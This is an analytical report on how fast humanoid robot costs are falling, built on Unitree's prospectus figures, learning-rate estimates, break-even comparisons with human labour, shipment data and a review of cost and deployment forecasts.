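Lawn mowers and driver assistance can be useful with software that isn't good enough for a robotaxi, which has to handle traffic unsupervised. A confused mower can usually stop on the grass, and a driver can take over from an assistance system. Cheaper parts are therefore likely to spread robots fastest in jobs where mistakes do little harm or a person is supervising. A humanoid that has to work alone in a busy home is more like a robotaxi, so cheaper parts would probably spread it more slowly.

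## How fast is the cost of humanoid robots falling?

The price of humanoid robots is falling much faster than the cost of making them. The best evidence comes from Unitree, which published detailed accounts to list its shares in Shanghai in 2026. The average price of its humanoids fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, but the average cost of making one fell only 16%. Full-size humanoids for factories have also become cheaper, but they still sell for about 20 times as much as Unitree's cheapest model.

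### Unitree's humanoids

Unitree's prospectus (2026) reports how many humanoids the company sold, the revenue from them and their cost of sales, which covers materials, production labour and factory overheads. The unit costs below are the filing's cost of sales divided by the number of robots sold.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Unit cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
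| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 73,200 | 88% |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 | 80,100 | 69% |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 | 61,300 | 63% |

The unit cost in 2025 was a little under $9,000. It rose in 2024 before it fell, which some accounts leave out. For example, China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) mentions only that the cost dropped from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200 yuan in the third quarter of 2025.

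Unitree's cumulative sales grew from 417 humanoids at the end of 2024 to 5,632 a year later, or 3.76 doublings. This gives

learning rate = 1 − (61,300 / 80,100)^(1/3.76) ≈ 7%

The same calculation with prices gives 11%. Both figures are below the 18% average for manufactured goods. Unitree (2026) said in a public clarification that it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, but using that number barely changes the result.

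A single yearly change gives only a rough estimate of the learning rate. If humanoid costs typically stray 10% from their trend in a year, as in the earlier example of forecast errors, the 95% range runs from about 2% to 12%. Starting from 2023 would add a second yearly change but make the estimate worse. The five robots sold that year were early H1s, Unitree's first full-size humanoid, and according to the prospectus, those sales aren't comparable with later ones because humanoids were scarce and buyers paid a high price.

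### Most of the price cut came out of profit

Between 2024 and 2025, the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell by 94,000 yuan, while the unit cost fell by about 19,000 yuan. The remaining 80% or so of the price cut came from Unitree's gross profit, which shrank from about 180,000 yuan per humanoid to 105,000.

Unitree started with a very high margin, so its prices could fall a long way even if its costs stayed the same. The lidar maker RoboSense, by contrast, started by selling at a loss. According to the prospectus, many new companies entered the market and Unitree lowered its prices in 2025 to protect its position, which resembles the end of the Boston Consulting Group's "price umbrella".

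Competition could lower the price considerably further. Cheng notes in *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* that Unitree's overall gross margin was well above those of its peers. The four rivals listed in the prospectus averaged 44% in 2025. If Unitree's humanoid margin fell to that level while its unit cost stayed at 61,300 yuan, the average price would drop by another third, to about 110,000 yuan. Extrapolating that decline would be a mistake, because the price can't stay below cost for long.

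Unitree's gross margin across all products did shrink in 2026, from 58.4% in the first quarter to 50.6% in the third, according to calculations in Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Revenue per yuan of production cost therefore fell 16% in six months, from 2.41 yuan to 2.02. Unitree's quarterly accounts don't separate humanoids from its other products, so some of this fall may reflect a change in which products it sold.

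*宇树科技Q3营收同比增长69.93%，扣非净利润下降17.42%，研发费用激增249.58%* (张, 2026) reports that Unitree's cost of sales grew about 78% in the first nine months of 2026, while revenue grew 56%. Inventories rose from 368 million yuan to 1.02 billion. 张 interprets this as preparation for expansion, which may well be right, but a company with large stocks also has a strong reason to cut prices if demand is weaker than expected.

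### The four-legged robots

Unitree has sold four-legged robots for longer and in larger numbers, so they give a better idea of its learning rate. The unit costs are again calculations from the prospectus:

| Year | Four-legged robots sold | Average price (yuan) | Unit cost (yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,121 | 38,300 | 21,500 | 44% |
| 2024 | 7,136 | 32,300 | 15,600 | 52% |
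| 2025 | 23,037 | 30,300 | 13,100 | 57% |

Here the unit cost fell 39% in two years, but the price fell only 21% because Unitree kept much of the saving as margin. A forecaster who had only prices would conclude that costs were falling faster for humanoids than for four-legged robots, when the opposite was true.

Unitree's cumulative sales, counted from the 2,403 robots it sold in 2022, grew from 5,524 at the end of 2023 to 35,697 at the end of 2025. This gives a learning rate of about 17%, close to the average for manufactured goods. Leaving out the 2022 sales lowers the rate to between 13% and 14%, because the same fall in cost is spread over more doublings of cumulative sales. If Unitree had sold another 5,000 robots before 2022, the rate would be 22%.

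The product mix also changed. In 2024 the Go2, a cheaper consumer model, made up more of the sales, which lowered the average price. Industrial models such as the B2 later became more important and raised the margin. The learning rate was about 24% in 2024 and 11% in 2025, but the totals don't show whether learning slowed or customers chose more expensive machines.

### Is 7% too low or too high?

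The average cost of a humanoid can fall without any model getting cheaper to make. Unitree launched the G1, a medium-sized humanoid, in May 2024, and it soon outsold the full-size H1. Unitree's prospectus says the G1 has a lower price, unit cost and margin than the H1, but it doesn't give separate figures for the two models. Suppose, hypothetically, that an H1 always costs 120,000 yuan to make and a G1 always costs 55,000. If the H1's share of sales fell from 39% to 10%, the average cost would fall from about 80,000 yuan to about 61,000. That would account for the whole decline Unitree recorded in 2025.

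The decline probably wasn't all due to the mix. Unitree reports that better production processes and cheaper purchasing lowered the unit cost of its humanoids. The list price of a single model provides a rough check, since changes in the mix don't affect it. The basic G1 cost 99,000 yuan at its launch, and 郑 reports a starting price of 85,000 yuan in August 2026. That is a 14% decline in a little over two years, compared with 36% for the average humanoid in 2025 alone.

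Accounting for shared parts raises the estimated learning rate instead. According to the prospectus, some of the humanoids' components also fit the four-legged robots, which helped keep the humanoids' costs low from the start. By the time Unitree sold its first five humanoids, it had already made motors and joints for thousands of robot dogs. Counting only humanoids therefore exaggerates how much new experience Unitree gained in 2025. Counting both types, cumulative sales grew from about 13,100 to 41,300, which is 1.66 doublings instead of 3.76. The same fall in the cost of a humanoid then gives a learning rate of 15%.

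This second figure is also rough, because a humanoid has more joints than a robot dog and the two don't share all their parts. But it shows that the learning rate could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15%, depending on how much of the cost decline came from the switch to the G1 and which robots count toward experience.

Some of that experience comes from other industries. Guo Tao, a researcher quoted by China Daily, estimates that robot makers can get more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and reducers, from existing electric vehicle supply chains. This makes the first robots cheaper, but their cost then falls more slowly, as with other mature parts.

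Across all Unitree's products, materials rose from 73% of production costs in 2024 to 82% in 2025, while labour fell from 12% to 8%. Unitree's prospectus attributes the change partly to more efficient production and partly to the growing share of humanoids, which use more expensive materials. Because labour is now such a small share of costs, even a fully automated factory could save only a few percent more, and most further reductions have to come from the parts.

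Unit cost also leaves out research. Unitree spent about 50 million yuan in 2025 on its three projects to develop two-legged robots, or roughly 9,600 yuan per humanoid sold. Its spending on AI models is growing much faster. Unitree spent 19% of its revenue on research in the third quarter of 2026, according to Z Finance. *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026) attributes much of the increase in research spending to developing those models and paying for the computing power to train them. Even if its hardware is cheap, a company that wants to recover these costs will eventually have to charge customers for them.

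### Prices in 2026

Humanoids now range in price from less than a laptop to more than a luxury car. The table combines starting prices with average revenue per robot, where makers publish only that:

| Robot | Yuan | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 | Starting price |
| Unitree R1 | 29,900 | Starting price |
| Booster K1 | 29,900 | Starting price |
| Unitree G1 | 85,000 | Starting price |
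| Astribot T1 | 89,900 | Starting price |
| Leju Kuavo | 308,100 | Average selling price, 2025 |
| UBTECH full-size humanoids | 641,000 | Average revenue including services, first half of 2026 |

Unitree cut the starting price of the R1 from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). A dual-arm version starts at 26,900 yuan. These machines are small and basic. The R1 is about 1.2 metres tall, and its cheapest version has no dexterous hands.

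The R1's low price mostly reflects a cheaper design rather than a sudden drop in the cost of humanoids. Unitree shipped about 5,900 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), which roughly doubled its cumulative total. At a learning rate of 7%, that would lower the average unit cost from 61,300 yuan to about 57,000. The R1 sells for about half that, including value-added tax. Either Unitree can build an R1 for far less than its average humanoid, or it is selling the R1 at a loss.

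EngineAI, a humanoid maker in Shenzhen, describes a much faster fall in cost. In TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), EngineAI's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, says that a humanoid for practical work in factories and homes now costs less than 100,000 yuan, while a comparable robot cost more than 1 million yuan three years earlier. A tenfold drop in three years would mean that costs fell by more than half each year on average.

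The starting figure of a million yuan is doubtful, though. Unitree's first five H1s, which are full-size humanoids, cost an average of 73,200 yuan each to make in 2023. Zhao may be comparing an early price with a current production cost, or an expensive research robot with a simpler product. He also gives no production numbers, so his claim can't be used to calculate a learning rate.

Clearance sales are even less informative about cost, because a seller who needs cash or storage space will accept whatever buyers offer. In June 2026 the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported, under the headline *人形机器人价格大降价*, that humanoids which had cost nearly 1 million yuan a year earlier, with a waiting list, were being sold in bulk for "50,000 yuan a truckload". Such sales do show how quickly an older humanoid loses value, which matters to anyone hoping to spread its purchase price over several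 years of work.

Western companies have published fewer prices, and most of those are plans. When the Norwegian-American company 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it asked $20,000, or $499 a month. The purchase price is more than four times that of an R1, but NEO is adult-sized and has dexterous hands. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus should eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000. The parts of the Optimus Gen 2 cost an estimated $55,000, and Tesla would have to cut that by about 64% to cover the cost of parts at a price of $20,000. Figure, another American company, introduced its third humanoid in 2025 without publishing a price.

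### Why a small robot and a factory robot need separate curves

Size by itself greatly affects the cost of a humanoid. If a robot is enlarged from 1.3 metres to 1.7 metres with the same proportions and materials, its height increases by a factor of 1.31 and its weight by 1.31³, or about 2.2. The turning force needed to hold out an arm depends on the arm's weight and length, so it increases by a factor of 1.31⁴, or about 2.9. The larger robot therefore needs stronger motors and gears, and a bigger battery to run them, even when it carries nothing. Lighter materials can reduce the difference, but they cost more.

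A robot that moves parts in a factory also has to carry a load, place it accurately and repeat this for most of the day. A robot that dances at an exhibition doesn't need to carry anything, can rest between shows and can have simple fists for hands. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes humanoids that handle bins, sort parcels, assemble components and inspect products. Staff can replace the battery in the company's latest industrial model in two minutes, which matters little on a stage but prevents a lot of downtime on a production line.

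UBTECH's revenue shows how much more such robots cost. According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), the company earned 820 million yuan from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, an average of about 760,000 yuan each. The sales figure covers only robots taller than 160 centimetres and excludes toys and remote-controlled machines. According to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026), the company sold 921 in the first half of 2026, at an average of about 641,000 yuan each.

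That is a 16% fall while UBTECH's cumulative sales almost doubled, which suggests a decline of about 17% per doubling. But the revenue includes services, so the average could fall because customers ordered less installation work, even if the robot's price stayed the same. UBTECH doesn't publish a gross margin for its humanoids. If they earn the company's overall margin of 44.7%, each one costs about 354,000 yuan to make and support, nearly six times Unitree's average in 2025.

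Leju's Kuavo is priced between the two companies' robots. Its average price dropped nearly 26% in 2025 but was still almost twice the average for a Unitree humanoid. The larger robots are also getting cheaper, but from a much higher starting price.

Putting all these robots on one curve would show a price decline that no buyer experienced. Suppose a market sells one 10,000-yuan robot for every 641,000-yuan robot, so the average price is about 325,000 yuan. If it later sells nine of the cheaper robots for every expensive one, the average falls 77%, to about 73,000 yuan, even though neither price changes. A similar shift is probably happening now, because cheap small models are multiplying and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) finds that more than 60% of humanoids still go to entertainment, research and data collection.

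Small and large robots use many of the same chips, cameras and batteries, and some of the same motors, so high sales of small robots should make large ones somewhat cheaper. But those sales do little to lower the cost of parts that only the larger robots need, such as heavy-duty gears and durable hands. A forecast for factory humanoids should count production of factory humanoids, and include production of smaller robots only for the parts they share.

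### How the forecasts compare

Some cost forecasts for humanoids have been too high and some too low, partly because forecasters rarely say what size of robot they mean. Goldman Sachs wrote in *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen in a year from $50,000–$250,000 to $30,000–$150,000, a decline of about 40%. Its analysts had expected 15 to 20%.

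Unitree's humanoids cost about $11,000 each to make in 2024, just over a third of the low end of Goldman's range of $30,000 to $150,000. UBTECH's robots cost about $53,000, if the estimate is right, which is well within the range. Goldman's range therefore seems reasonable for factory humanoids but far too high for small ones. McKinsey gave the same range for a humanoid's parts in April 2026. Either the more capable robots have not become much cheaper since 2024, or analysts have been slow to update their figures.

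The Bank of America Institute's forecast has a similar problem. In 2025 it expected the parts of a humanoid to cost about $35,000 by the end of that year, and $13,000 to $17,000 between 2030 and 2035, with mostly Chinese components. Unitree's average humanoid already cost less than the 2035 figure, including labour. But the bank's typical robot has 30 actuators and a pair of dexterous hands, while the basic versions of Unitree's most popular models have fewer joints and no dexterous hands, so Unitree's lower cost doesn't mean that costs fell ten years ahead of the forecast.

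Bain's 2025 forecast avoids some of this trouble because it predicts a percentage. It has production costs falling 60 to 70% by 2035, which is 9 to 11% a year. Unitree's unit cost fell more than twice as fast in 2025, by 23%, and UBTECH's revenue per humanoid was about 24% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But Unitree's cumulative production was growing more than tenfold a year, a rate it can't sustain.

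The number of robots needed to fulfil Bain's forecast depends almost entirely on the learning rate. Starting from Unitree's 5,632 humanoids and its 2025 unit cost, these are the cumulative totals that Unitree alone would have to reach:

| Learning rate | For a 60% fall in cost | For a 70% fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, as for its humanoids | 42 million | 690 million |
| 17%, as for its four-legged robots | 180,000 | 520,000 |

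At 17%, Unitree could get there well before 2035. JPMorgan, as 张 reports, expects it to sell 111,600 humanoids in 2028 alone. At 7%, even the smaller decline would take eight times as many humanoids as there are industrial robots in the world's factories. Unitree's accounts for 2026 and 2027 should narrow the range considerably, if it keeps reporting humanoids separately and buyers don't switch again, to a smaller model.

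## At what price does a robot undercut a worker?

A robot undercuts a worker when it does the same work for less money. On plausible assumptions, a $25,000 humanoid working at half human speed would already undercut a worker who costs $30 an hour. But robots reach that speed only in narrow tasks, and a robot that needs a full-time supervisor would cost more than the worker even if the robot itself were free. Most buyers in 2026 want humanoids for research, entertainment or collecting training data, where the robot doesn't have to compete with a worker's wage.

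### The cost of an hour's work

The cost per hour of useful work is

(purchase price / lifetime working hours + maintenance + energy + supervision) / speed

Maintenance, energy and supervision are costs for each hour the robot runs. Speed is the work the robot completes in an hour as a fraction of what a person completes in the same time. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper on a robot control model, counts only successful tasks per hour, so time spent on failed attempts lowers the speed.

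Suppose a humanoid costs $25,000, a little below the 2026 average, and runs for 4,000 hours a year over three years. Maintenance costs 15% of the purchase price each year, and one supervisor, who costs $30 an hour, looks after five robots. These numbers are illustrative:

| Cost | Per running hour |
|---|---|
| Purchase ($25,000 / 12,000 hours) | $2.08 |
| Maintenance ($3,750 / 4,000 hours) | $0.94 |
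| Energy | $0.10 |
| Supervision ($30 / 5 robots) | $6.00 |
| Total | $9.12 |

If the robot works at half human speed, it costs $18.24 to do what a person does in an hour. Cutting the purchase price by 80%, to $5,000, lowers this by only 26%, to $13.41. At a learning rate of 20%, a price cut that large takes more than seven doublings of cumulative production.

### Why speed and supervision matter more

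Changing one assumption at a time shows how little of the cost depends on the hardware:

| Change to the example | Cost per hour of useful work | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | $18.24 | – |
| Purchase price 80% lower | $13.41 | −26% |
| Free robot with free maintenance | $12.20 | −33% |
| Full human speed | $9.12 | −50% |
| One supervisor per 50 robots | $7.44 | −59% |
| A quarter of human speed | $36.48 | +100% |
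| One supervisor per robot | $66.24 | +263% |

Doubling a robot's speed halves the cost per unit of work, because the same spending covers twice as much work, while doubling the number of robots per supervisor lowers it by only a third. But the number of robots per supervisor varies more widely than speed does, so supervision can make the larger difference in practice.

Edwards (2026), in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop*, describes the two extremes of how many robots one person can handle. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's movements directly, so every robot needs its own operator. If people step in only when a robot meets something unusual, one person can supervise 50 or more. Edwards is the technology chief of Plus One Robotics, which sells this kind of supervision for parcel handling, so the higher figure may be optimistic for other work.

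The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how often they need help. *Habilis-β* measures this as the mean time between interventions, which is the running time divided by the number of interventions. If a robot needs help every 10 minutes and each intervention takes two minutes, one person can supervise at most five robots. Supervising 50 would require each robot to run for 100 minutes between interventions. In practice, one person can supervise fewer than these figures suggest, because two robots sometimes need help at once.

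Small differences in success rate therefore have a large effect on cost. Suppose a robot attempts 360 operations an hour, and a person needs two minutes to fix each failure. At a 95% success rate, the robot fails 18 times an hour and needs 36 minutes of that person's time, so one person can't keep up with even two robots. At 99% one person can handle about eight, and at 99.9% about 80, or more if the robots can recover from some of their own mistakes.

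### The break-even price

With the lifetime and maintenance assumed in the example, the highest purchase price at which the robot matches a worker's cost is

8,276 × (worker's hourly cost × speed − supervision per running hour − $0.10)

Each $8,276 of purchase price adds $1 to the hourly running cost, including maintenance. Against a worker who costs $30 an hour, the break-even prices are:

| Robot's speed | One supervisor per 5 robots | One supervisor per 50 robots |
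|---|---|---|
| A seventh of human speed | none | $30,000 |
| A quarter | $12,000 | $56,000 |
| Half | $74,000 | $118,000 |
| Full human speed | $198,000 | $242,000 |

"None" means that the robot would be too expensive even if it were free. If a supervisor costs the same as a worker, the robots under one supervisor must together do more work than one worker. With five robots per supervisor, each must work at more than a fifth of human speed.

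Lower wages sharply reduce the break-even price. If the worker and the supervisor both cost $10 an hour, a half-speed robot that shares a supervisor with four others breaks even at $24,000 instead of $74,000. A robot that pays for itself in an American factory may therefore be a bad purchase at the same price in a country with lower wages.

McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* puts the product cost at which humanoids could compete with workers across mainstream sectors at $20,000 to $50,000. In the example, robots at those prices cost $17 to $24 per hour of useful work. The same article puts the cost of prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000, and at the upper end of that range the purchase price does determine whether a robot undercuts a worker.

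This largely explains why Edwards reaches the opposite conclusion about what holds humanoids back. He argues that the technology is mostly ready and that cost is the main problem, citing a leading developer's figure of several hundred thousand dollars per robot. At $300,000, the robot in the example would cost about $85 per hour of useful work, and better supervision could lower that only to $74. Price cuts matter much more at that level than they do once a robot costs about $25,000.

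Forecasts of very low hourly costs often leave out factors such as supervision and work speed. According to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*, the research firm IDTechEx expects the average humanoid to cost about $37,000 by 2030 and its operating cost to fall below $5 an hour in heavily used industrial settings. Under the example's assumptions, a $37,000 robot costs $4.57 per running hour before supervision. If one person supervises five robots and the robots work at half human speed, the cost rises to $21 per hour of useful work. IDTechEx warns that a robot's hourly cost is not directly equivalent to a person's.

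The purchase price also matters more when the robot is often idle. IDTechEx calculates that a humanoid bought in 2026 can pay for itself in about six months with heavy use but needs about 15 with moderate use. McKinsey reports that most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge. In a factory with one eight-hour shift, a robot works at most about 2,000 hours a year. Over three years, that limit raises the cost in the example from $18 to $24 per hour of useful work.

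Falling hardware costs could affect demand from households much more than demand from factories, provided the robot can do the housework. Suppose a $20,000 robot saves its owner 10 hours of housework a week for three years, and the owner supervises it without pay. At the same maintenance rate, each hour saved would cost about $19, nearly all of it for hardware. An 80% cut in the robot's price would lower that to about $4.

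### Who buys humanoids now

Makers shipped over 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the recent growth.

According to Counterpoint Research, 60% or more of humanoid shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and data production, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in six months, and some of those were for trials.

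A robot's cost per hour of useful work hardly matters to most of these buyers. Universities buy humanoids to study them, and theme parks buy them because visitors want to see them. Yangtse Evening Post's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026) describes more than 300 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot working eight hours a day at a park in Hengqin, where they greet visitors, give directions and play table tennis. Such a robot can be worth its price even if it works more slowly than a human employee.

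Data production means recording robots' movements to train AI models, often while a person controls the robot. A robot used this way can create work for an operator instead of replacing a worker. Demand for training data may also shrink if developers find cheaper ways to get it. Current sales are therefore a poor guide to how many robots employers would buy as workers.

Other research firms give different totals for the first half of 2026. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, reports the count from IDC, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) the one from Smart Analytics Global. The last column is the remainder after subtracting the two largest makers:

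| Research firm | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |

IDC has the lowest figure for Unitree but the highest total, because it counts more than twice as many robots from the smaller makers as either of the others does. ChinaTechNews (2026) reports an even higher estimate from a Chinese industry alliance, which puts shipments by Chinese makers alone at over 30,000.

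Definitions explain some of the disagreement. Besides deciding whether to include wheeled models, analysts have to choose whether to count robots when the maker builds, ships or installs them. The bank Morgan Stanley counts only external sales and excludes prototypes, pre-order trials and robots that makers use themselves, as the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports. The totals for 2025 vary for similar reasons:

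- The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments, according to Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*.
- Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counted installations.
- IDC (2026) counted over 18,000 shipments.
- Interact Analysis counted more than 20,000 robots produced.

The breakdowns by use differ even more. iFeng's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) reports IDC's finding that research, education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69% of shipments in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8% in 2025. IDC also recorded the first sales to households, mostly of small, cheap models for companionship and teaching children. Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classifies more than 70% of shipments as "industrial and commercial". Service, manufacturing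 and logistics add up to only 37% in Counterpoint's breakdown, so Smart Analytics Global probably counts some entertainment or data collection as commercial.

IDC and Counterpoint agree that the share of practical uses is rising, but from a low level. Wang of Interact Analysis writes that only about 10% of the humanoids produced in 2025 went into real-world applications, and that most of those applications were small proofs of concept.

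### How fast and reliable are robots?

The best robots already match human speed at simple warehouse tasks, but most robots that handle objects are several times slower. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence for the research organisation Epoch AI and found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Most of the results below come from the developers' own demonstrations and deployments:

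| Robot and task | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan arm, picking and stowing goods | over 99% | close to human |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading boxes | over 99% | apparently faster than human |
| Humanoids at the battery maker CATL, inserting connectors | 99% | human |
| Figure's humanoid, sorting packages | over 95% | 4 times slower |
| ByteDance's GR-RL, threading shoelaces | 83% | 5 times slower |
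| Physical Intelligence's robot, turning a key | about 52% across a set of hard tasks | 5 times slower |
| Google DeepMind's robot, lacing a shoe | not given | 4 times slower |

The figures for Vulcan and Stretch come from interviews with roboticists about warehouse deployments. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000 but is used in real warehouses, where far cheaper humanoids mostly don't work yet. Warehouses will evidently pay for a robot that does one job quickly and reliably. Vulcan, Amazon's robot arm, also works under easier conditions than most workers do, because it stays in one place, operates in an area without people, and calls for help when it can't handle an item.

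Figure's result comes from an uncut one-hour video, which is better evidence than the usual short clips. At a quarter of human speed, the robot in the cost example would need to cost less than $12,000 to undercut a worker who costs $30 an hour. Humanoids may have become faster at sorting parcels since. Edwards puts the best demonstrations at around 1,000 parcels an hour under controlled conditions, but specialised sorting robots handle between 1,300 and nearly 3,000.

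Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Long hours get more work from each machine, but running the example robot for 20 hours every day lowers the cost of that work only from $18.24 to $15.51, because someone has to supervise the extra hours too.

They see transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining, as the main bottleneck. Warehouse operators can arrange shelves to suit a robot, but homes and building sites keep changing. Robots running Physical Intelligence's models have folded laundry and tidied up in homes they had not seen before. Developers have not shown that their robots can do most other household tasks in unfamiliar homes.

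### What independent tests find

Independent tests give much lower figures than the best demonstrations. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available models on a robot arm with a two-finger gripper, which had to move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. None could do this without extra training, so each learned from the same 13 hours of demonstrations. The operator did not know which model was running.

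The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, achieved 13.8% of the throughput of a person controlling the same arm remotely, or about a seventh. Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 did about as well. Operators had to trigger a safety stop in 4.2% of runs with each of these models and in 18.6% of runs with the worst model, Hugging Face's SmolVLA.

Comparing the robots with remote operators makes them look more competitive than they are. The operators averaged 10.5 seconds per item, but a person working by hand takes about 2.7. The best model's throughput was about 4% of that person's. With the other assumptions in the example unchanged, it would cost more than $200 for a robot to do what that person does in an hour.

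The test covered only one simple task and used each model's standard training recipe, which a company preparing a robot for real work would improve on. The score also counts an unrecoverable failure as 240 seconds of lost time, so it understates the robots' speed, but slowness and failures both add to a buyer's costs.

General-purpose AI models are also too slow at controlling robots directly. *Roboclock* (November 2026) tested six of them on a real arm, with 10 attempts at each of six tasks. On two of the tasks, every completed attempt exceeded the time limit, which was four times what a person needs. The two leading models averaged about 54 points under a rubric that gives credit for individual steps, compared with 28.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 23.7 for Claude Opus 5.5.

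It is hard to compare robots by their published success rates because the number of trials is often tiny. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on robot models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per task. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so it might need help constantly or only occasionally.

Larger evaluations are starting to appear. *FailBench* (2026) describes RoboArena, in which evaluators at seven institutions compared seven models over 600 trials without knowing which model was which. In ManipulationNet, a central committee checks every performance that developers submit.

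### What factories report

Some factory deployments look much better than the benchmarks, mainly because the robot repeats one task in a fixed setting. CATL reports a 99% success rate at human speed for a robot handling connectors, which would be impressive if accurate, because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag.

AgiBot also reports that its robots separate good products from faulty ones with a 100% success rate, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The report does not give the number of trials for that figure. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive successes.

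AgiBot's setup times may be more informative. Its first workstation took about four months to go live, but later copies took one to two weeks. Two engineers working on setup full time at $60 an hour each would cost about $83,000 over four months, more than three times the price of the robot in the example. If one robot worked for 12,000 hours at half human speed, that setup would add $14 to each hour of useful work, while a two-week setup would add $1.60. Factories with many identical workstations are therefore likely to benefit first.

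Safety can add further costs. McKinsey notes that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit had to work in partly separated areas during its trials in Amazon warehouses. A humanoid can fit into spaces designed for people, but a factory loses much of that benefit if it must keep people away from the robot.

### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

Whether robots can work faster and more reliably depends largely on how well they use their hands, and some developers hope they can learn this by watching videos of people. Rodney Brooks, whose company made the unsuccessful Baxter robot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that this won't work. Human dexterity relies on touch, with thousands of sensors in each hand, and a video doesn't record what the fingers feel. Brooks also argued that AI learned to handle speech and images from large collections of suitable data, and that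 no comparable collection exists for touch.

Later results partly support Brooks's argument. Physical Intelligence's robot can put a key into a lock and turn it without force sensing, which suggests that cameras can replace touch in more tasks than his argument implies. But the robot learned from data collected for the task, and its developers haven't shown it opening unfamiliar locks. Its success rate of about 52% across a set of similarly hard tasks is also far too low for unsupervised work.

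These successes don't show that video of people is enough to train a robot. The models in Arkhangelskiy's test had already trained on large datasets or learned the task from scratch, and all of them needed demonstrations on the actual robot before they could move a spoon between bins. The strongest developers combine several kinds of training data, including simulations and recordings of robots, so their progress is weak evidence about learning from video alone.

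Some developers are also adding touch sensors. Figure's third humanoid has them in its hands, along with cameras in its palms, and BMW plans to use it after a trial of the previous model at its South Carolina factory. If Brooks is right, useful hands will need more touch sensors, which are still expensive and poorly standardised, and makers will find it harder to cut hardware costs while improving the robot's speed. If cameras and better software are enough, the same cheap hand could do more work each year at the same price.

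## How many robots do falling costs imply, and by when?

Falling costs alone imply far fewer robots than the best-known forecasts. If humanoids got cheaper but no more capable, yearly sales would probably rise from about 55,000 in 2026 to between 80,000 and 230,000 in 2035. Forecasts of tens of millions a year, or even a billion, also assume that robots become able to do a large share of manual work. The fastest forecasts also assume that advanced AI helps build the factories.

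### Todd's billion robots a year

In January 2025 Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, estimated how fast robots could join the workforce if they became good enough to do many physical jobs. The argument has five steps:

1. A humanoid costs about $100,000, and makers produce perhaps 10,000 a year.
2. Cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, so a thousandfold increase (ten doublings) lowers it to about $10,000.
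3. A humanoid contains about a tenth of the material in a car, so it could eventually cost $1,000. Todd doubles this to $2,000 because the parts for fine movement may stay hard to make.
4. A $10,000 robot that works day and night for three years costs about $0.40 an hour, and maintenance roughly doubles that. With cheap AI the total stays under $1 an hour, so buyers would want about a billion robots a year.
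5. Car factories turn out 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each. If they converted to 80 kg robots at 50% efficiency, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion, perhaps in under five years.

The starting price in Todd's estimate fits only full-size factory robots. UBTECH earned roughly $108,000 for each one in 2025 but sold just 1,079, while Unitree's smaller humanoids sold for about $24,000. Starting from 1,000 robots a year instead of 10,000 would add about three doublings on the way to the same output and halve the final cost, so Todd's estimate is too cautious on this point.

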